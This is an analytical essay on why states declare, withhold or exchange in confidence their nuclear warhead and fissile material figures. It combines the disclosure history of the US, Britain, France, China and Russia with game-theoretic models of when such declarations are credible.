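Some of the benefits of a declaration come before anyone else reads it, because officials must first work out what their country owns. Fetter expects even very general declarations to make governments improve their accounts. He also urges governments to start early, while the people who ran the old plants can still explain discrepancies.

Britain's experience supports his point. The 1998 defence review that gave the country's totals also led to a study of how the material had been produced. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, officials were to have an initial report ready by spring 2000. The ministry published the account behind the HEU total, *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium*, in 2006, eight years after Britain declared that total. By then, companies had destroyed many of the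 early records.

A government could carry out the same audit and keep the results to itself. A rival would still benefit a little, because a state that knows what it has is more likely to notice a theft.

An early declaration also provides a starting point for later agreements. Podvig thinks states could design a programme to eliminate fissile material without initial declarations, but that declarations are probably critical to its success. It helps to obtain them before negotiations begin, because until someone proposes a limit, a state does not know whether it would benefit from a high figure or a low one. If it later wants to change its declared figure, it will have to explain why.

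### What governments have published, and who followed

The United States published its plutonium account partly to encourage "other nations to declassify and release similar data", according to the US Department of Energy's *Plutonium*. The department commissioned a history of its highly enriched uranium in 1996 for the same reason, but did not release it until 2006, as Aftergood (2006) reported in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Released*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Review of the U.S. Highly Enriched Uranium Declaration*, the study had been finished for more than five years, and the department released it unwillingly under the Freedom of Information Act. When Podvig reviewed the field in 2016, Britain was the only other nuclear-armed state that had followed with accounts of its own military material.

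The United States has been less consistent about warheads. In 1993 it rejected a German proposal for an international register of nuclear weapons. The following year it released its own totals for 1945 to 1961, and in 2010 the Obama administration published the rest. Yearly figures followed until 2018, after which the Trump administration refused to release them. The Biden administration resumed publication in October 2021, refused for the next three years, and then released a figure for September 2023 in 2024. Kristensen and colleagues were still relying on that figure in early 2026.

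A government that stops publishing its figures is not necessarily hiding a build-up. The stockpile stood at 3,822 warheads in September 2017, 3,750 in September 2020 and 3,748 in September 2023. A rival who inferred a build-up from either gap in this series would have been wrong, at least by the government's own later figures.

Some of the published numbers also embarrassed the administration that released them, which makes them a little easier to believe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Updated Nuclear Stockpile Figures Declassified* notes that the total for 2015 showed President Obama had cut the stockpile less than any other president since the Cold War.

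Britain and France followed the American example after 2010 and provided more information about their warheads, though not their full histories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency* lists Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as having provided none. In 2021 Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and announced that it would stop publishing the number it held, a policy it reaffirmed in 2023 and 2025. In a speech on 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and ended the publication of French figures, according to Flatoff's *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

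Macron's stated reason, quoted in European Pravda's *Macron* (2026), was "to put an end to any speculation". The silence will probably increase speculation, since analysts now know that the arsenal will grow but not by how much. In Britain and France, but not in the United States, silence coincided with a decision to allow or order more warheads.

The Federation's analysts argue that a country should publish regardless of what its adversaries do, because openness limits worst-case planning and lets citizens judge their government. Opponents reply that publishing gives adversaries a military advantage, or that the United States should publish only if its adversaries do too. The record gives little reason to expect other countries to follow. In thirty years of American releases, only two have partly done so, and neither now publishes the size of its arsenal.

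### The civil plutonium reports

States have more regularly declared their civil plutonium, most of which comes from the used fuel of power reactors. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* records that in late 1997 Belgium, Britain, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland and the United States wrote to the agency about how they would manage this plutonium. Under the resulting guidelines, which the agency issued in 1998 as document INFCIRC/549, the nine states agreed to report their civil plutonium every year.

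Countries that declare their civilian plutonium to the IAEA do not all report the same thing. Japan and the other states without nuclear weapons report all their plutonium, while Russia and China report only what they have separated from civilian power reactor fuel. The United States includes plutonium made for weapons and later declared surplus. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), the reports for the end of 2024 covered about 379 tonnes. Only about 146 tonnes were under international safeguards, the inspections and accounting carried out by the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom. For the rest, other countries have the owner's figure and a promise not to use the material for military purposes.

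A rival can sometimes compare one country's report with another's. Japan reported 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, and a separate Japanese document put 21.7 tonnes in Britain and 14.1 tonnes in France. Britain reported holding 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so both totals are large enough to include Japan's share. If Japan had claimed 20 tonnes in France, its figure would have contradicted France's. Rivals can't check a weapons stock this way, because only its owner has custody of it.

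China's last report gave a stock of 40.9 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 2016, enough for 10 to 13 weapons. By March 2026, China had submitted none of its reports for 2017 to 2024. Other countries have occasionally missed a report. The United States skipped its report for 2023, and Britain was late in sending that year's figures to the IAEA but published them at home. One missing report means little, but eight in a row are more significant, particularly because China was expanding its capacity to produce plutonium at the time.

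Without official figures, analysts have estimated how much plutonium China's civilian plants could produce. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, calculates that this plutonium could support about 100 additional warheads a year in the 2020s and 200 a year from the 2030s, leaving political risks aside. These estimates of capacity are not evidence that China has diverted any plutonium. Regular reports would not have settled whether China had done so, since nobody could fully check them, but they would have given outsiders a declared civil stock to compare with the plants' output.

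### When a figure makes matters worse

In the worked example, the rival's average estimate rises above 130 tonnes if the state declares 130, 140 or 150, which happens 52 per cent of the time. Changing the numbers would not remove this problem. If the rival's original odds were sound, the estimates it might hold after the declaration must average out to its earlier one, so a declaration that might lower the estimate might also raise it. A declaration helps by reducing uncertainty, but if the state has a large stock, it may do so by confirming the rival's fears.

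Fetter thinks transparency generally improves security only when states are reasonably comfortable with the status quo. He warns that declarations by India and Pakistan could create public pressure for nuclear superiority and start an arms race, and that a declaration by Israel could encourage its neighbours to seek weapons of their own. The German scholar Harald Müller proposed that the three states declare only their fissile material. Fetter replies that others could easily work out from the declared amount the largest number of warheads it could make.

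Pakistan shows how large the difference can be. Experts estimate that it has 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 0.62 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for roughly 510 to 650 typical weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 170. A declaration of material alone could therefore suggest an arsenal three or four times its likely size. But the estimates of Pakistan's material are already public, so Indian planners can make the same calculation now. An official figure would mainly add authority, which may matter more to voters and politicians than to military staffs.

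A declared total might also help an attacker. Suppose a rival has located 60 of a state's warheads but thinks the state may have up to 100. An attack that destroyed all 60 could still leave the state 40 to retaliate with. If the state declares that it has only 60, and the rival believes it, the rival no longer has reason to fear those 40. Fetter raised this possibility even for a simple national total, and advised China to make only the most general declarations until its forces could survive a first strike.

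A figure that nobody can verify is less dangerous to a state with a vulnerable arsenal than a fully verified one, because an attacker would have to risk its own cities on a number supplied by the country it was about to attack. If the attacker thought there was even a one in five chance that the declaration was false, as in the worked example, it would have to allow for a one in five chance of retaliation.

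China's arsenal is also less vulnerable than it was when Fetter wrote. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China has about 620 warheads, and they cite American assessments that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and keeps a missile submarine on near-continuous patrol. So fear of a first strike is a weaker reason for China to withhold its total than it was in 2003, though it may still be a good reason to hide where the warheads are.

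## When rivals can believe what they tell each other

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so states that knew each other's strength and resolve should usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two reasons they sometimes fail. A state may be unable to commit to a bargain, or it may have private information about its capabilities and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. A weak state, for example, may want to look strong to get better terms. Fearon adds that leaders have a reason to share what they know, because the truth might reveal a settlement. But a rival that can't check what it hears has to work out whether the speaker would gain by lying.

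A message is cheap talk if it takes no resources to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think such messages can still have value, because the listener's response affects both sides. If a misinformed listener would do something that also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth, even to an enemy. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a crisis in which a threatened state can arm, seek allies or strike first, as well as back down or stand firm. In his model, an adversary's cheap talk can change what the threatened state believes about the adversary's intentions.

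### Why a rough figure can be more believable than an exact one

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when interests only partly overlap. A sender knows some quantity, such as the size of a stock, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. Both would want a higher action if the quantity were higher, but they disagree about how high, and the receiver knows by how much. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium the sender in effect divides the scale into bands and reports only which band the true figure is in.

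Suppose a state has between 100 and 200 tonnes of plutonium, with every amount equally likely. A rival will arm in proportion to its average estimate of that stock. The state wants the estimate to be 10 tonnes too low, so that the rival arms a little less, but not much lower than that, because looking weak might invite an attack.

The rival could not trust exact figures. If it did, a state with 175 tonnes would declare 165, and if the rival corrected by adding 10 to every figure, the state would subtract 20. But the state could truthfully report whether it had more or less than 170 tonnes. The rival would estimate 185 tonnes after the higher message and 135 after the lower one. A state with 175 tonnes would like an estimate of 165, which is closer to 185 than to 135, so it would send the higher message.

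The boundary is the stock $x$ at which the state is indifferent between the two messages. If $b$ is the number of tonnes by which it wants to mislead the rival, then

$$x-b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{100+x}{2}+\frac{x+200}{2}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=150+2b.$$

The boundary is 170 when $b=10$ and reaches 200 when $b=25$, where the higher band disappears and the rival learns nothing. If the state wanted to mislead the rival by only 2 tonnes, it could credibly distinguish five bands. The lowest would be 36 tonnes wide and the highest only 4, because a state that wants to look smaller has little reason to invent a high figure.

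By this reasoning, a rival should trust the rough size of a declared stock more than the exact figure. But it can trust even the rough size only if the declaring state has some reason not to mislead it too far. The careful cheat in the last section, which declared 110 tonnes whatever it had, had no such reason, and cheap talk from a state known to have those preferences would convey nothing. Cheap talk also conveys nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Even where the state would tell the truth, its rival may ignore it, and then the state has no reason to choose its words carefully.

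### A promise not to build

States also tell each other what they intend to do. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to build more weapons. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to show restraint, A should do the same, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to build, A should build too, because 2 is better than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual building are therefore both stable, although both states prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

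If A thinks B will restrain with probability $p$, restraint is the better choice when

$$4p>3p+2(1-p),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Talk could solve the problem if states believed each other's promises of restraint, since each would then have every reason to restrain itself. Aumann (1990), in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, argued that such a promise may carry no information. If A secretly means to build, it gets 3 if B restrains itself and only 2 if B builds, so A still gains by persuading B that A will restrain itself. Since A would make the promise whatever it intended, B learns nothing from hearing it.

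Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to bring about cooperation. They call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. A promise of restraint in the arms game is self-committing but not self-signalling. Farrell had earlier argued that it matters when the speaker decides. Aumann's objection is compelling if A has already decided to build before it speaks, but if A is still undecided, it may reason that B will believe the promise, which makes keeping it A's best choice.

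Two laboratory experiments tested the disagreement and produced very different results. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, had students in Barcelona play three versions of Aumann's game for money. When one player in each pair sent the other a note stating their intended move before choosing it, the pairs reached the best joint outcome 86 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without notes. But when senders had to choose their move before writing the note, the results were not dramatically different from those without notes, as Farrell's argument would suggest.

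*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment in Manchester in which both players could send messages at the same time. Messages raised the share of best joint outcomes only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent. Even after both players had promised to cooperate, they did so less than half the time. The share of rounds in which only one player cooperated rose from 27 to 47 per cent, so talk led more players into the outcome they most wanted to avoid. In a similar game without Aumann's problem, where a player who chose the safe option had no stake in what the other did, messages raised the share of best joint outcomes from 2 to 70 per cent.

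Players in Clark and colleagues' version of Aumann's game and in one of Charness's had to be seven-eighths confident that their partner would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile, so the risk of trusting a partner does not explain the gap between the two experiments. The temptation to deceive may explain part of it. A player who chose the safe option earned more if the other cooperated than if the other also played safe, by 20 per cent of the best payoff in Manchester but only 11 per cent in Barcelona. In the arms game above, the gain is 1 point out of 4, or 25 per cent, so the Manchester result may be the better guide. Neither experiment is strong evidence about governments, which have far more at stake than students playing for small sums.

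Talk is much less useful if building alone earns a state more than mutual restraint. If it earned 5 points instead of 3, each state would do better by building, regardless of what the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. When Charness's students played a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them kept the promise.

### Arms races driven by fear

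In the arms game, each state knows the other's payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption. Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building has a cost $c$, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and each state knows only its own cost. A state that builds alone gains $\mu$ from its advantage, and a state that does not build while its rival does loses $d$. The table gives one state's payoffs.

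| | Rival builds | Rival restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | $-c$ | $\mu-c$ |
| **Restrain** | $-d$ | $0$ |

The two states' costs are independent and both are below $d$, so each state would rather build than be the only one without the weapons. A state whose cost is below $\mu$ builds regardless of what its rival does. Any other state would prefer mutual restraint and would build only for fear that its rival might.

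If a state thinks its rival will build with probability $p$, it will build when

$$c<(1-p)\mu+pd.$$

Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, $\mu$ is 1 and $d$ is 200. Only 1 per cent of states are committed builders, but the chance of facing one makes every state with a cost below 3 build. That raises the chance of facing a builder to 3 per cent, so states with costs below 7 build as well. The share of states that build then rises to 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 per cent, even though 98 per cent of pairs contain no committed builder.

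Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens for any positive $\mu$, however small, if

$$F(c)\,d\ge c\quad\text{for every possible cost }c,$$

where $F(c)$ is the share of states with a cost of $c$ or less. There must be enough states with low costs for the fear to keep spreading. If such states are rare, or if each side has a fairly good idea of the other's cost, the fear can die out before it reaches everyone.

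Now suppose that each state can send one message, either the conciliatory "Dove" or the aggressive "Hawk", before deciding whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race would still be certain if tough states said Hawk and peaceful ones said Dove. Saying Hawk would lead the rival to arm, so the toughest states would say it only if saying Dove also failed to prevent a race.

Their solution has three groups of states. Normal states, which have the highest costs, say Dove and intend not to build. Very tough states, which have the lowest costs and include all the committed builders, also say Dove but then build. Fairly tough states, in between, say Hawk. If both sides say Hawk, neither builds, because each has learned that the other is not a committed builder. If one says Hawk and the other Dove, both build. If both say Dove, normal states do not build, but very tough ones do.

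Solving their equations for the numbers above shows that 7.2 per cent of states are very tough, 11.4 per cent are fairly tough and 81.5 per cent are normal. The next table gives the average payoff from each strategy for one state in each group. In the last column, the state builds only if its rival says Hawk.

| State | Cost of building | Say Hawk | Say Dove, then build | Say Dove, restrain if the rival also says Dove |
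|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 3 | −2.7 | **−2.2** | −14.7 |
| Fairly tough | 12 | **−10.6** | −11.2 | −15.7 |
| Normal | 50 | −44.3 | −49.2 | **−20.0** |

A very tough state mainly wants its rival to stay unarmed, so it says Dove, as most states do. A normal state accepts a small risk of betrayal because building is expensive for it. A fairly tough state finds that risk too high but doesn't want to build unnecessarily, so it says Hawk, which ensures that both sides do the same thing.

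The absence of fairly tough states among the doves also makes a Dove message worth trusting. A normal state that hears one knows that its rival is either normal or very tough. Without the fairly tough states, the doves include too few likely builders for the fear to spread.

In this example, talk reduces the chance that both sides build from 100 per cent to about 21 per cent. Both hold back about 68 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases, nearly 12 per cent, a very tough state arms alone against a normal one. If only one state in a thousand were a committed builder, both would hold back 88 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström's claim that talk can make an arms race very unlikely therefore holds only if committed builders are extremely rare and states settle on this way of using the messages. In another equilibrium of the same model, both sides hold back only about half the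 time when committed builders are very rare. States may also always ignore the messages.

If talk ever prevents a race in this model, committed builders must also sometimes deceive peaceful rivals and arm against them unnoticed, because no committed builder would reveal its plans. So a rival that refuses to exchange declarations is not necessarily the most dangerous one. Russia's refusal to discuss the American draft of 1995 could have come from a cautious state as easily as from a hostile one, and a state bent on building might have gladly agreed to the exchange.

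Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their strategies with historical cases. In 1912 the British wanted to avoid a battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. Germany took a hawkish line, and a race followed. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have involved sincere doves on both sides. These cases show that the strategies are recognisable, but they don't test the model, in which states decide only once and have no internal politics. Baliga and Sjöström also warn that their results do not apply to a decision to attack if striking first brings a large advantage.

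### Claims that a state can prove

When a speaker can prove a claim, silence can be revealing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, who assumed that a speaker could withhold information but not lie.

Suppose, as in the last section, that a state has 110, 120, 130, 140 or 150 tonnes of plutonium, with each amount equally likely. This time the state can prove how much it has, and it wants its rival's average estimate to be as low as possible.

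1. If every state stayed silent, the rival would estimate 130 tonnes. States with 110 or 120 would therefore prove their figures.
2. Silence would now mean 130, 140 or 150 tonnes, an average of 140, so a state with 130 would prove its figure too.
3. The average for silent states would rise to 145, so a state with 140 would also speak.
4. Only a state with 150 tonnes would have nothing to gain by speaking, so the rival would take silence to mean 150.

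This reasoning fails if states have other reasons for silence. If half of all states refused to reveal their stocks for security reasons, whatever they held, a state with 140 or 150 tonnes could hide among them, and its rival would estimate its stock at only about 134 tonnes.

It also fails if proof is impossible. A state can prove that it has at least 100 warheads by displaying them, but it can't prove that it has no others. Silence is therefore more damaging to a state that wants to look strong than to one that wants to look harmless. Rivals have reason to suspect a bluff when a state boasts of a large arsenal but shows nothing, whereas a state that claims a small arsenal couldn't prove it even if the claim were true.

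### Gestures that cost something

A state that can't prove its good intentions may still be able to make a gesture that a hostile state would find too risky to imitate. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that such gestures can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applies the idea to Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

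In the arms game, the gesture must sacrifice more than a committed builder would gain from it but less than a peaceful state would. Suppose both sides will build unless one of them first makes a unilateral cut that persuades the other to restrain. A peaceful state gains 2 points by persuading its rival, because mutual restraint is worth 4 and mutual building is worth 2. A committed builder gains only 1, because it will build anyway and get 3 instead of 2. A cut that sacrifices 1.5 points is therefore worthwhile only for the peaceful state. A sacrifice of half a point would be worthwhile for both, so it would not reveal which type of state had made it, and a sacrifice of 3 would be worthwhile for neither. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* reports that laboratory tests of Kydd's model strongly support the direction of the effects it predicts.

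Even an unverified declaration can harm the state that makes it, if it gives away secrets or if it is false and is exposed years later. But these risks reassure a rival only if they are greater for a dishonest state than for an honest one. The risk of exposure meets that condition, but the risk of giving away secrets may not, because only an honest state reveals its true position.

### Enough information to reassure, but too much for safety

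Inspections might let rivals verify each other's declarations, but they can also create a security risk. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough about a state's arming to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

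In the arms game, suppose that inspections would guarantee mutual restraint but expose each state to a danger that takes away $e$ points. Each state would then get $4-e$ points from the agreement, compared with 2 from an arms race, so the states would sign it only if $e$ were less than 2. If $e$ were 3, they would build arms, although both would prefer mutual restraint and inspectors could confirm it. Coe and Vaynman's main results also hold when both sides may arm, according to the online appendix to their article.

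An unverified exchange lets each state decide how much to reveal. A state could declare a national total, for example, without listing its sites. But its rival gets less reassurance and has to rely more on what it already believes about the state's intentions.

### When an unverified exchange should help

We can use the arms game to work out how confident each state must already be that its rival is peaceful. Suppose two peaceful states promise each other restraint, and each believes the other is peaceful with probability $q$. Otherwise, the other is a committed builder, which would make the same promise. If peaceful states keep their promises, $q$ is also the chance that the other will show restraint, so restraint is again the better choice when $q$ is above two-thirds.

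The exchange should therefore help most when each side is already fairly confident that the other is peaceful, but would build anyway for fear that the other was about to. With $q=0.8$, restraint yields an average of 3.2 points, compared with 2 if both sides build. The promises give peaceful states a reason to expect restraint from each other, even though they add no information about who is peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström's model gives a more favorable result because its messages also distinguish some states from others. Declarations of stocks must also meet Crawford and Sobel's condition that the declaring state does not want to mislead its rival by too much.

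If $q$ is only 0.5, building yields 2.5 points and restraint yields 2, so promises should change nothing. They should also change nothing if the two sides already expected restraint, or if building alone yields so much that a state would build even when sure of its rival's restraint.

An exchange can mislead even when trust is justified. With $q=0.8$, a state that trusts its rival still has a one in five chance of ending up unarmed against a builder, with 0 points instead of 2. If it has overestimated its rival and the true chance is 0.4, restraint would yield an average of 1.6 points, less than the 2.4 from building. In 1935 Britain made a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of its own, but Hitler had no intention of keeping it. By Baliga and Sjöström's account, the British knew that his real military strength was hard to assess but thought trusting him was a chance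 worth taking.

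## Why declarations are exchanged in confidence

A state that declares its stockpile in confidence gives the figures to its main rival and withholds them from everyone else, including its own citizens. Fetter points out that the established nuclear powers already know how to build sophisticated weapons. They have little to learn from each other about design, whereas a government or group that wants its first weapon could learn something useful. Confidentiality protects a state against third parties, but it doesn't help a state that wants to hide its position from its rival, which is best placed to use the figures against it. This may be why Russia turned down the American draft of 1995 even though Washington had offered to keep the figures private.

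### What the figures could give away

Two totals that look harmless can reveal a secret when a reader divides one by the other. If a state declared 10,000 warheads containing 40 tonnes of plutonium, the average would be 4 kilograms per warhead. In a large arsenal, that average would cover many designs. But Britain said in 1998 that it would keep only one type of warhead, so the same calculation would give the amount of plutonium in a British warhead.

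Dismantlement figures can reveal how well a state's warheads last. Suppose a state keeps $N$ warheads and replaces each one when it wears out, dismantling $D$ a year. Their average life in years is

$$L=\frac{N}{D}.$$

Bukharin and Luongo put the life of Russian warheads at 10 to 15 years and that of American ones at about 30. With 4,000 warheads each, Russia would have to replace 270 to 400 a year and the United States about 130. A rival who read in a declaration that Russia had 4,000 warheads and replaced 400 a year could work out that they lasted ten years. This calculation is reliable only if the arsenal stays the same size, and in 1995 both arsenals were shrinking.

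Measurements reveal more than totals do. In the 1989 experiment on the cruiser *Slava*, scientists also recorded the warhead's gamma rays for 24 minutes. Hafemeister reports that they found uranium-232, a sign that the uranium had been in a reactor before the Soviet Union enriched it. Russian atomic energy officials told Bukharin in 1991 that the security services were unhappy about the experiment. In an American trial in the late 1960s, inspectors watched workers take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes with nothing hidden from view, and the official report concluded that such access would reveal classified information.

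Some design secrets are too sensitive to share even in confidence. Bukharin and Luongo's examples are the features that give American warheads more explosive power for their weight, and any weakness that would let a nearby nuclear explosion disable a warhead. An intelligence service could combine a small new fact with what it already knew and use computer models to work out the rest.

A list of warhead storage sites would help thieves as well as attackers, and the United States classifies even the dates and times when it moves warheads. Fetter adds that naming the sites could provoke protests, and that the United States might be especially reluctant to identify its bases in Europe.

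Governments also have reputations to protect at home. Fetter expects them to be reluctant to admit that their plutonium and uranium accounts do not balance, although he thinks an early admission is better than an unexplained revision later. Governments may find it easier to admit a two-tonne gap to foreign officials who have the same problem than to voters who will ask where the plutonium went.

Commercial secrets matter mainly for civilian plants. The IAEA keeps states' reports on their nuclear material confidential, and Fetter presumes it does so to protect companies. Military stockpiles involve no such commercial interests.

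### What secrecy costs

Confidentiality keeps the figures away from people who might notice that they are wrong. Anyone can compare Japan's civil plutonium report with Britain's because both countries publish theirs. If each independent reader had a 5 per cent chance of spotting a false figure, a group of three would have a 14 per cent chance of catching it and a group of thirty would have a 79 per cent chance.

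In practice readers are not independent, and some are better than others at testing a declaration. A rival's intelligence service has satellites, informers and old files, so a confidential declaration still reaches the reader best equipped to test it. Confidentiality weakens checking most when an outsider knows something the rival doesn't, as when a retired engineer remembers a building that is missing from the list.

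A state that catches a rival lying in a confidential declaration may find it hard to respond. To accuse the rival in public, it would have to disclose a figure it had promised to protect, and perhaps also how it learned the truth. The liar therefore risks less than it would with a published declaration.

Secrecy could make a declaration more or less honest. A government that wants to look strong to its voters might admit a weakness to its rival only in private. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, removing the public audience may reduce the state's incentive to mislead, and so let it convey more information. But a state that dealt privately with several rivals could give each a different figure, and they would find out only if they compared what they were told.

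Governments outside a confidential exchange gain little from figures they can't see. Many of the states that have renounced nuclear weapons want evidence that the nuclear powers are reducing their arsenals. Two nuclear powers that exchanged totals in private could tell those states only that the exchange had taken place.

Fetter therefore thinks states should publish unless they have a compelling reason not to. If the nuclear powers can tell each other how many warheads of each type are at each facility, he sees no reason to hide those numbers from the world. His argument is strong for national totals but weaker for counts at each facility, because he also cites theft and public protest as reasons to keep precise locations private.

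### The American proposal to Russia

The proposal began in the US Senate. When senators debated START I in 1992, they worried that Russia could quickly put stored warheads back on its missiles, and that it might lose control of its weapons and material. An amendment by Senator Joseph Biden required the president to seek an arrangement for monitoring the number of stockpiled weapons as part of any further agreement on strategic arms. By Fetter's account, the Clinton administration also wanted openness to make it easier to give Russia aid, and to win support for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

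In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to make their nuclear reductions transparent and irreversible. A joint working group set up that May had five subjects:

- a legal agreement to protect the secrets they exchanged;
- the exchange of stockpile data;
- spot checks on the data for fissile material;
- inspections of plutonium and uranium parts from dismantled warheads;
- seals and other ways of tracking warheads and their parts before and after dismantlement.

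At their summit on 28 September 1994, the presidents promised to exchange "detailed information" on their total stocks of warheads and fissile material, and on the safety and security of those stocks. They also promised to develop a process for doing so regularly. Their officials discussed the stocks again in December, at a meeting of the commission led by Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin.

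The presidents repeated the promise on 10 May 1995, the day before the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made the treaty permanent. Under the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility of the Process of Reducing Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the two governments were to exchange data and negotiate mutual monitoring of stores that held surplus material from dismantled warheads. They also declared that they would not make weapons from this surplus material, from newly produced material or from material in their civil programmes. The presidents could make these promises in public at once, but the governments could not exchange the figures until they had an agreement to protect them.

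As well as current totals, the draft that Washington presented in June 1995 asked for yearly figures on warheads dismantled since 1980 and fissile material produced since 1970. This history would have made the totals easier to test, but only a little. For warheads,

$$N_{1980}+A=N_{1995}+D,$$

where $A$ is the number assembled since 1980 and $D$ the number dismantled. The draft asked for both quantities on the right but neither of those on the left. Suppose Russia had declared 25,000 warheads and 20,000 dismantlements. American analysts would then have known that the stock in 1980 and everything assembled since came to 45,000. If they believed that the Soviet Union had 30,000 warheads in 1980, they could infer that it had assembled 15,000 more. If that seemed impossible, they would know that something was wrong, but not whether it was their own estimate or one of Russia's figures.

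The history of fissile material was just as incomplete. It left out the stock in 1970 and everything the two states had since used up or thrown away, so nobody could have calculated a full balance from it. Because it began in 1970, it also left out the years with the worst records, when most of the gap in the American plutonium account arose.

### The missing legal agreement

American law hindered even this limited exchange. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids the government from sharing secret nuclear weapons data with other states except for mutual defence. To give such data to Russia, Washington needed a treaty-like document called an Agreement for Cooperation. Congress had amended the act in its defence legislation for 1993 and 1994 to let the administration negotiate one.

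The joint statement of May 1995 made the same condition explicit: "No information will be exchanged until the respective arrangements enter into force." Bukharin and Luongo report that the two sides broadly agreed on how to protect the data, but that the negotiations were difficult and delayed everything else. Russia's nuclear trade complicated matters further, because under American law the president might have had to judge whether Russian exports were helping weapons programmes in countries such as Iran, where Russia had agreed in 1995 to build a new power reactor.

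The law can explain a delay but not Russia's refusal to discuss the draft, since negotiators can discuss which figures to exchange without revealing any. The American plutonium figures didn't have to stay secret either. In February 1996, eight months after offering to exchange such figures in confidence, the United States published its plutonium account, but it kept its current number of warheads secret until 2010.

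### Why Russia refused

Russia ended the talks in autumn 1995 after a review by its ministries and agencies. James Goodby, the American who chaired the working group, recalled that some of its Russian members "gave the impression" that the proposed exchange went well beyond what they were prepared to consider. This is one negotiator's view of the other side, but it fits what Russia was willing to discuss at the time.

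A US-Russian agreement of December 1994 allowed specialists to exchange information on technology for keeping warheads safe and secure (copy kept by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 1994). It even let them assess what had already been published about warhead design and recommend rules for further publication. Its list of subjects did not include the number of warheads.

Russian recollections suggest a similar boundary. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), an official who vetted joint projects says work on the safety and security of warheads was "not too sensitive to allow us to cooperate". Lev Ryabev of the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran Russia's weapons plants, says his side had expected to discuss warheads. But these officials were describing cooperation between laboratories, not the refusal of 1995.

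Other explanations concern the politics at the time. Bukharin and Luongo, drawing on participants and outside observers, list the approaching Russian presidential election, poor coordination between Russian agencies, lack of interest at the Ministry of Atomic Energy, resistance from the Federal Security Service, and inconsistent attention from senior American officials. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords* reported that American officials also suspected that recent personnel changes in the Russian government were a cause.

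The election does not explain well why the failure lasted, since Yeltsin won in July 1996 and the talks did not resume. Resistance from the security services fits the later record better. After the talks collapsed, American and Russian laboratories began to study how inspectors could monitor the dismantling of warheads, starting with a contract worth about $400,000. The success of this first project helped overcome doubts at the Ministry of Atomic Energy, and by 1998 the US Department of Energy was spending $10 million a year on the programme. Although the researchers worked only with hypothetical cases, models and demonstrations of equipment, the security services interrupted the work in November 1998.

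Russia also would have learned much less from the exchange than the United States would have. The CIA's estimate of the Russian arsenal was uncertain by 5,000 warheads, while the United States had already published enough for others to estimate its arsenal reasonably well.

Moscow worried most about the thousands of warheads that the United States planned to keep in reserve under START II, enough to double the number on its missiles and bombers. Under the 1995 draft, Moscow would have learned how many warheads the United States had in total, but none would have been removed. Russia wanted proof that the reserve warheads had been destroyed, whereas Washington most wanted to know about Russia's short-range weapons. When Russian and American experts met in November 1998, a summary on armscontrol.ru listed these two problems first among the unresolved policy questions.

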